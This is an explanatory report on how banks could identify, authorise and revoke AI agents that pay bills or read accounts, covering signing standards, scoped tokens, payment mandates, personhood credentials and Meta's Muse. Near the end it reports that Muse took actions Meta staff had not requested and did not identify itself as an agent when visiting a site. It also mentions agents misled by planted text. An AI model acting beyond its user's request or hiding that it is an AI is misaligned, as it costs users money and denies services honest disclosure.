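In October, regulators privately welcomed the restrictions on agents. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026), published on 7 December, said that regulators were reportedly examining whether lenders were unfairly trying to hold customers liable for what agents do. A regulator can consistently support a bank's efforts to block unvetted agents and still object if the bank makes customers bear all the losses from any that get through.

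PYMNTS described the examination as reported, not officially announced. It is evidence of interest, but far from a finding that any bank has broken the law. It could end with advice to banks, a change to particular clauses or no action.

The law may take longer to change. In January, the Consumer Bankers Association thought immediate changes were unlikely and perhaps unnecessary, given that the Trump administration wanted to let AI develop. Paige Pidano Paridon of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, took a more open position before Congress. In the institute's *AI Agents Raise New Questions Around Liability*, she says regulators and Congress should carefully consider the implications of payments by agents. The National Consumer Law Center wants Congress to watch how consumer protection law applies to agents and to reject any industry request for exemptions.

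Rosenberg and Mumgaard ask in *Shoppers Paradise or Nightmare* whether Congress will need to update the Act or regulators will first try to work with the existing rules. The CFPB could settle part of the third version without Congress by adding an example about a misled agent to its commentary. Making the bank or the developer pay in the first version would be harder, because the exception that leaves the loss with the customer is in the Act itself.

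## Letting agents identify themselves

An agent could identify itself to the bank and show what the customer has allowed it to do. With detection alone, the bank has to guess who or what is using the account, and its terms and Regulation E only determine who pays afterwards. This approach requires delegation, in which the customer grants the agent limited authority, ideally in a form that the bank can check and the customer can withdraw.

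Suppose a customer wants an agent to look up the balance of a checking account and then pay a $200 electricity bill. An agent with the customer's password can do both, but it can also do everything else the customer can. With the standards in the table, the same errand takes six steps and the agent never needs the password. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes many of the internet's technical standards.

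| Step | Main standard | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes a key | Web Bot Auth, a method for identifying automated visitors | IETF working-group draft |
| The agent signs its request | HTTP Message Signatures, on which Web Bot Auth builds | Published in 2024 |
| The customer approves limited powers at the bank | OAuth, the usual way to grant access without sharing a password; the Financial Data Exchange (FDX) interface | In wide use, mainly for account data |
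| The bank issues an access token | OAuth, with an extension called DPoP that ties the token to a key | Published; DPoP dates from 2023 |
| The payment carries a record of consent | Separate schemes from Google, Visa and Mastercard | Early versions, aimed mainly at shopping |
| The customer revokes access | OAuth token revocation | Published in 2013 |

Most of the parts needed for agents to identify themselves exist, but engineers have not agreed on how to combine them. *DAAP* (2026), an individual proposal posted at the IETF in March, states that no common standard yet lets a service verify an agent, confirm that a specific person authorised its action and cancel that authority everywhere at once.

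### The developer's key and the agent's signature

The developer first creates a private key, which makes signatures, and a linked public key, which anyone can use to check them. Under the Web Bot Auth draft written for the IETF, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the developer publishes its public keys at a web address. That address serves as the agent's name, so the bank can still recognize the agent after the developer replaces a key.

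To ask for the balance, the agent sends a web request with a cryptographic signature that shows which key holder sent it. One header contains the signature, a second describes what it covers and when it expires, and a third gives the address of the public keys. The bank's server fetches the keys, or uses a recent copy, and checks the signature. An impostor can put Meta's address in the third header but can't produce a matching signature without Meta's private key.

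According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature doesn't show the website who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A thief can register a web address and sign every request correctly. A thief with a stolen password could also send a well-known company's agent to the account, and the company would sign the thief's requests with its real key.

The signature may also cover less of the request than a bank would want, at minimum only the bank's site name and the address of the keys. Anyone who captured such a minimal signature could attach it to a different request to the same bank until it expired. The encrypted connection makes capturing one hard, but the draft recommends only that signatures expire within 24 hours. According to the blog post *web-bot-auth*, Cloudflare recommends about one minute.

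The amount of the $200 payment would normally be sent in the body of the request. The signature covers the body only if the agent adds a digest, a short code computed from the contents. Meunier and Major make the digest optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages. A bank that accepts payments this way should require it.

An agent on the customer's own laptop is harder to fit into this system. If the developer put its private key in the program, anyone who downloaded the program could extract the key and sign as the developer. Each laptop could have its own key, but Meunier and Major warn that websites could use a key tied to one person to track that person. A company could instead sign requests on its own server, but an open-source program may have no company to run one.

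The work is running late. According to the same blog post, the working group was due to submit its main specifications for approval by 30 April 2026, but Meunier and Major's text was still a working-group draft on 1 September. Companies are already using the method. Cloudflare, for example, checks these signatures for the websites it protects.

### Approval at the bank

In the usual form of OAuth, the agent's developer sends the customer to the bank's website. The customer logs in there and sees which company is asking for access and to what. If the customer agrees, the bank gives the developer an access token without sharing the customer's password.

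US banks already do this for data. Under Wells Fargo's *Connect Account Information Terms and Conditions*, customers prove their identity to the bank, accept the terms and choose which accounts to share. The data can include transaction history, tax data and date of birth as well as the balance, so an agent that needs only the balance may receive much more. FDX, an industry body, publishes a common interface for sharing this data, so aggregators don't have to write a separate program for every bank.

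OAuth identifies the developer to the bank, but each bank issues a different identifier. *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), another individual proposal at the IETF, criticises this for leaving the software without an independent identity. It proposes that the agent sign every request with a key linked to its token. Whichever design is adopted, the bank needs both a signature to identify the agent and the customer's approval to let it act.

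Permission to pay needs more detail than permission to read. A simple OAuth permission is often a short label such as "payments", which would let the agent pay anyone any amount. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can specify, for example, a single payment of up to $200 to a named electricity company. *PACT* (2026), also an individual proposal, combines this extension with CIBA, an OpenID Foundation standard that lets the bank ask for approval on the customer's phone, outside any browser the agent is operating.

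### Access tokens and the $200 payment

After the customer approves read-only access, the bank issues the agent a token for that access. An ordinary token works for whoever holds it, so a thief who copies one can use it until it expires. DPoP also requires the agent to prove with each request that it holds a particular private key, so a copied token is useless without that key. An agent on a laptop can create its own key for each bank, so DPoP also suits agents that can't safely carry a developer's key.

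The bank's server can now return the balance, but the agent can't pay the bill with a read-only token, so it has to ask for a second approval. The Personal Agent Protocol offers one way to arrange this. Meta is developing it with the software firm Sierra and others as a standard for dealings between people's agents and companies. Charles (2026), in *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11*, describes software for the protocol in which the company proposes an important action as a numbered version, the customer approves that exact version, and the agent then confirms it. If the bank followed this design, changing the amount or the payee's account would create a new version, which the old approval would not cover.

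Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, records the user's approval in a signed document called a mandate. Google introduced the protocol in September 2025 with about 60 other organisations, and VentureBeat reported that one purpose was to let an agent complete a purchase when its user is not there to approve it. The trade site PPC Land describes mandates as proof of the user's intent, with an audit trail that nobody can later deny. Version 0.2, released on 28 April 2026, added what Google calls "Human Not Present" payments.

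A mandate signed for one exact payment is good evidence that the customer approved it. A mandate signed in advance, such as "pay my household bills up to $200 each", is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the customer set a limit, not that a particular bill was genuine or that the customer would have paid it. It would still be better than the shared password in the $3,000 example, because the bank could reject a payment above the limit instead of arguing about it later.

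Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on Web Bot Auth. According to AAIF, an industry foundation for agent standards, the signed request also includes whether the agent is browsing or trying to pay. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Visa had promised spending limits, approval steps and lists of approved merchants for purchases through ChatGPT. Visa would handle disputes much as it does now, by asking whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. Mastercard's Agent Pay issues card tokens for agents to use, and in March 2026 Mastercard published Verifiable Intent, its own design for a consent record.

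These schemes were built mainly for purchases from merchants, where card networks can impose rules on everyone involved. No single network can do that for transfers between bank accounts, which are the transactions large banks worry about most. The FIDO Alliance may bring some of the designs together. It has formed working groups on payments by agents, and PPC Land reports that Google contributed AP2.

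Two other bodies are at an earlier stage. NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper in February 2026 proposing a project to test how existing identity standards could apply to software agents. The OpenID Foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) concluded that current standards suit simple cases, such as one agent using one company's service, but leave problems unsolved when agents pass tasks to other agents.

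### Taking access away

If the customer wants to stop the agent, the bank can cancel its token, and the agent's next request fails. The customer doesn't have to change a password or rely on the developer to delete one. The bank also records when it cancelled the token, which would make Wells Fargo's rule that customers keep evidence of having revoked an agent's authority mostly unnecessary.

Wells Fargo's data-sharing service already works roughly this way. Customers can withdraw their permission at any time by telling the bank which company and accounts it covers. But the bank can't recall data it has already sent, and under the bank's terms only the company is responsible for keeping that data secure. Cancelling a token also wouldn't recall a payment the agent had already submitted.

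Revoking a customer's permission differs from withdrawing a developer's key. If thieves stole the key that signs a popular agent's requests, the developer would remove it from the public address, but banks that had kept a copy would go on accepting it until they refreshed. With the settings in Meunier and Major's sample file, that could take a day. Their draft has no faster way to cancel a key. A bank would be wise to keep its own way to refuse all of an agent's requests, which would also help if the agent received a faulty update.

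### The four questions again

Signatures, tokens and approvals answer different parts of what a bank needs to know.

| Evidence | Person or software? | Whose software? | Did the customer let it in? | Does the customer want this payment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid signature | Probably software | That of whoever controls the key's address | Unknown | Unknown |
| Token approved at the bank | Usually software | That of the company the customer approved | Yes, within limits | Unknown |
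| Approval of the exact payment | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, for this payment | Yes, if the customer read it |
| None of these | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The first column is less certain than it looks, because a customer may briefly take over the agent's browser while the software keeps signing.

The last column remains the hardest. When $2,000 left an account after a roof repair, an agent that followed its instructions, one that misread them and one misled by planted text would all have presented the same signature and token. A well-identified agent can still misjudge what its user wants. Meta knew exactly whose agent Muse was acting as, yet PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (2026) reports that some of Meta's own employees complained of Muse taking actions they had not requested.

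Asking the customer to approve the exact payment would catch many misreadings, but would interrupt them each time. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) suggest instead that software translate a customer's plain-language instructions into precise permissions that a service can enforce and an auditor can read. "Pay the electricity bill if it looks normal" might become a limit of $200 a month to one payee. The translation can also be wrong, but the customer can read it before the agent starts.

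### Agents that stay silent

A bank still has to detect agents that don't declare themselves. Meunier and Major insist that a website can learn nothing about a visitor from the absence of a signature. Both a customer banking by hand and a thief's program would send unsigned requests.

If agents declare themselves, the detector's flags could become less reliable. In the invented example earlier, agents made 10,000 of a bank's 10 million daily logins, and 16% of the detector's flags were right. Suppose nine in ten of those agents now declare themselves. The detector catches 950 of the remaining 1,000 but still wrongly flags 49,950 people, so only about 2% of its flags are right. The undeclared agents would also be the ones with most to hide. The bank would need a detector with far fewer false positives, or would have to limit its checks to risky actions.

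Developers currently have little reason to declare their agents to a bank that refuses outside agents, because declared agents are the easiest to refuse. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Cloudflare's free controls fully blocked only the agent listed in Cloudflare's directory.

Loosemore (2026) describes a small test of Meta's agent in *Does Meta's Muse AI Agent try to pretend it's human?* A friend asked Muse to look up a rubbish collection date on a site that Loosemore runs. The site offered two interfaces for software, but Muse used the web pages and did not identify itself as an agent. One visit to one site is weak evidence of how Muse generally behaves, and its developer can change that behaviour in an update. But the test shows that providing a channel for agents doesn't guarantee they will use it.

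Loosemore also quotes a large-bank group's principle that everyone involved in a transaction should know when an AI agent is helping and on whose behalf. Agents are more likely to follow it if banks reserve benefits, such as faster access or a clear rule on refunds, for agents that identify themselves.

### Agent IDs and delegation credentials

A web address identifies a developer, but a bank may want to know more. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single conversation. This would help the bank executive who struggled to tell one agent from another. A bank could also use the ID to look up the system's safety certifications, its past incidents and whom to contact if it malfunctioned. They conclude that IDs are most justified where a system could have large effects, such as in financial transactions.

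South, Marro and colleagues connect the agent to its user with three credentials. The first identifies the user, the second the agent, and the third records what the user has delegated to the agent. All three extend OAuth and its companion for logins, OpenID Connect, so a bank could add them to systems it already has. An investigator could trace a disputed payment from the agent to the person who had allowed it.

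People who care about privacy worry about the same trail. If an agent showed one permanent ID everywhere, a bank, a pharmacy and a shop could compare records and discover they served the same person. Engineers can reduce the risk by giving the agent a different ID for each company. Charles's software does this for users, so a company doesn't learn who they are elsewhere. A bank knows its customer's name anyway, so the main benefit is that it can't follow the customer to other websites.

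### Proving that a user is a person

Another approach is to have people prove that they are people. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes how this might work. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that someone is a real person who has not already received a credential from it. The person stores the credential on a phone and can then prove to a website that they hold a valid one, without revealing their name or which credential it is. Each website sees a different pseudonym, so two websites can't match their users.

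The limit of one credential per person makes it hard for one operator to pose as thousands of people. This protection would be valuable on social media, but a bank would gain less from it because it already checks who its customers are when they open accounts.

A personhood credential would also not prove who is operating a session. A customer could unlock the phone, present the credential and then hand the session to an agent, much as customers can now read out a one-time code. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues suggest that agents could use the credentials to show that they act for a real person. For a bank, this seems more promising than using the credentials to keep agents out.

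Critics of such credentials fear surveillance and exclusion. An issuer that recorded every use could learn which services a person visits, and a government that controlled the only issuer could silence people by refusing them credentials. People without identity documents or a smartphone might be unable to get a credential. To address these risks, the paper proposes using cryptography to prevent issuers and websites from linking a person's activity, having several issuers so that no single one has too much power, and keeping other ways of getting access.

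Cryptography answers much of the first objection, if the software works as its designers promise. Answering the second depends on institutions. If banks made a credential compulsory, customers who couldn't get one would lose access to their own money. Banks would have to keep branches, telephone banking and ordinary logins open to these customers, and criminals would then try those routes.

Digital identity in the United States is also patchy. Daly lists six states that offer driving licences on a phone. Sweden and Norway, by contrast, have had BankID for years, and EU countries are due to offer identity wallets by the end of 2026. The FIDO Alliance's Andrew Shikiar told Daly that most Americans with a digital licence don't know what to do with it. He hopes an agent will one day be able to identify a verified person who authorised it to do specific tasks.

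### Who keeps the list of approved agents

A bank can learn an agent's name from its signature, but someone still has to decide which agents to admit. Meunier and Major leave this decision to each website. Their method requires no earlier relationship between the website and the developer, so a student could publish a key as easily as Meta could, though banks might not accept the student's agent.

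If every bank vetted every agent separately, the process might be affordable only for large developers. A shared list would save work, but whoever ran it could exclude rivals. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a related draft at the IETF, describes a standard card on which an agent's developer states its identity, purpose and keys. Employees of Cloudflare, Google and Amazon are helping to write these drafts, and all three companies have a commercial interest in which agents can reach which websites. However, the IETF develops its standards in public, and anyone can object.

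In *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, Mark Neely (2026), an adviser on technology and commerce, argues that an open protocol can be free to adopt but expensive to rely on, because the money goes to whoever runs the discovery of services, sets the default permissions or is in the session when a payment is made. He suggests asking who governs the standard and whether an uncertified agent can still get in.

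Banks lose money when an agent goes wrong, so they have good reason to check its developer's security first. That justifies published criteria, a deadline for decisions and some way to appeal, but not refusing a competitor's agent that meets the same criteria as the bank's own assistant. A bank with a lot of idle deposits would have a motive to delay approval, and a rejected developer would have little basis for challenging the decision without a right of access for agents that make payments.

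### The reported talks over an official route for Muse

Muse already has an official route to bank data through Plaid, as McGuirk (2026) announced on launch day in *Plaid powers Meta's new AI agent, Muse*. According to Stripe, when Muse shops with a one-time card number from Link, the number works only for the purchase the user has approved. Neither route requires Muse to have the customer's bank password, and the card number limits how much the agent can spend by mistake.

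The Personal Agent Protocol, announced on 6 October, could give the rest a way to identify themselves. The protocol's website, *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent*, describes the present choice as all or nothing, with companies trying to detect agents and agents trying to avoid detection. Under the protocol, users sign in on the company's page and choose what their agent may do, while the company decides which agents to allow. In a conversation, both sides also state whether a person or an AI is speaking. This would let a bank's call centre identify any agent that answered honestly.

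Banks would find some of the design too permissive. The agent can still sign in with the user's email and password if a company allows it, so a bank would have to turn that option off to end credential sharing. The first draft of the specification came out on 9 October. *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), from the independent tracker poppy.md, notes that customers can choose only read-only or write access for now, with finer limits planned. A bank would want at least a spending limit and a list of approved payees before it offered write access.

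It is unclear how involved banks are in the protocol. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) names eight companies behind it, including Walmart, Shopify and Stripe, and none is a large bank. The tracker counts ten organisations at the launch, so PYMNTS may have left some out. Beliūnas wrote on 26 October that some of the banks blocking agents were helping to design Meta's official access route, and that big banks were negotiating to sell access to agents. No bank has publicly confirmed this, but it would be consistent with Bank of America's statement that it was working with agent providers, and with Dimon's refusal of "just any" outside agent.

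Selling access would give banks a reason to let agents in, but it would also raise the gatekeeping problem, because Meta could pay fees that a small developer could not. Customers might end up covering those fees through the price of the agent.

Some smaller banks are moving faster than JPMorgan and the other large banks that restrict agents, according to Yang's *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*. A small bank has fewer idle deposits to lose and may win customers who want an agent. Richard Crone, a payments consultant quoted in American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*, thinks banks should govern incoming agents by extending the open banking systems they built for aggregators. This is the shortest technical path because those systems already handle consent and tokens, but banks would have to add payments and the evidence that goes with them.

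Meta launched Muse in Britain in November without access to financial information, according to FintecDaily's *Meta(META.US)个人AI助理Muse登陆英国惹恼金融业* (2026), a Chinese report. Meta said it was talking to regulators about how to introduce that access lawfully. The Financial Conduct Authority's head of innovation told *Wired* that Meta had declined to test Muse in the regulator's sandbox, a supervised trial scheme. David Postings, who leads the trade group UK Finance, wants technology platforms to pay their share when fraud starts on a platform and its AI helps the payment go through.

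British payment law may be a bigger obstacle than the technology. Natalie Lewis, a partner at the law firm Travers Smith, said the rules assume that a human authorises each payment. Even with a valid signature, a limited token and a signed mandate from its customer, a bank might not know whether the law would count a payment made by the agent alone as authorised.
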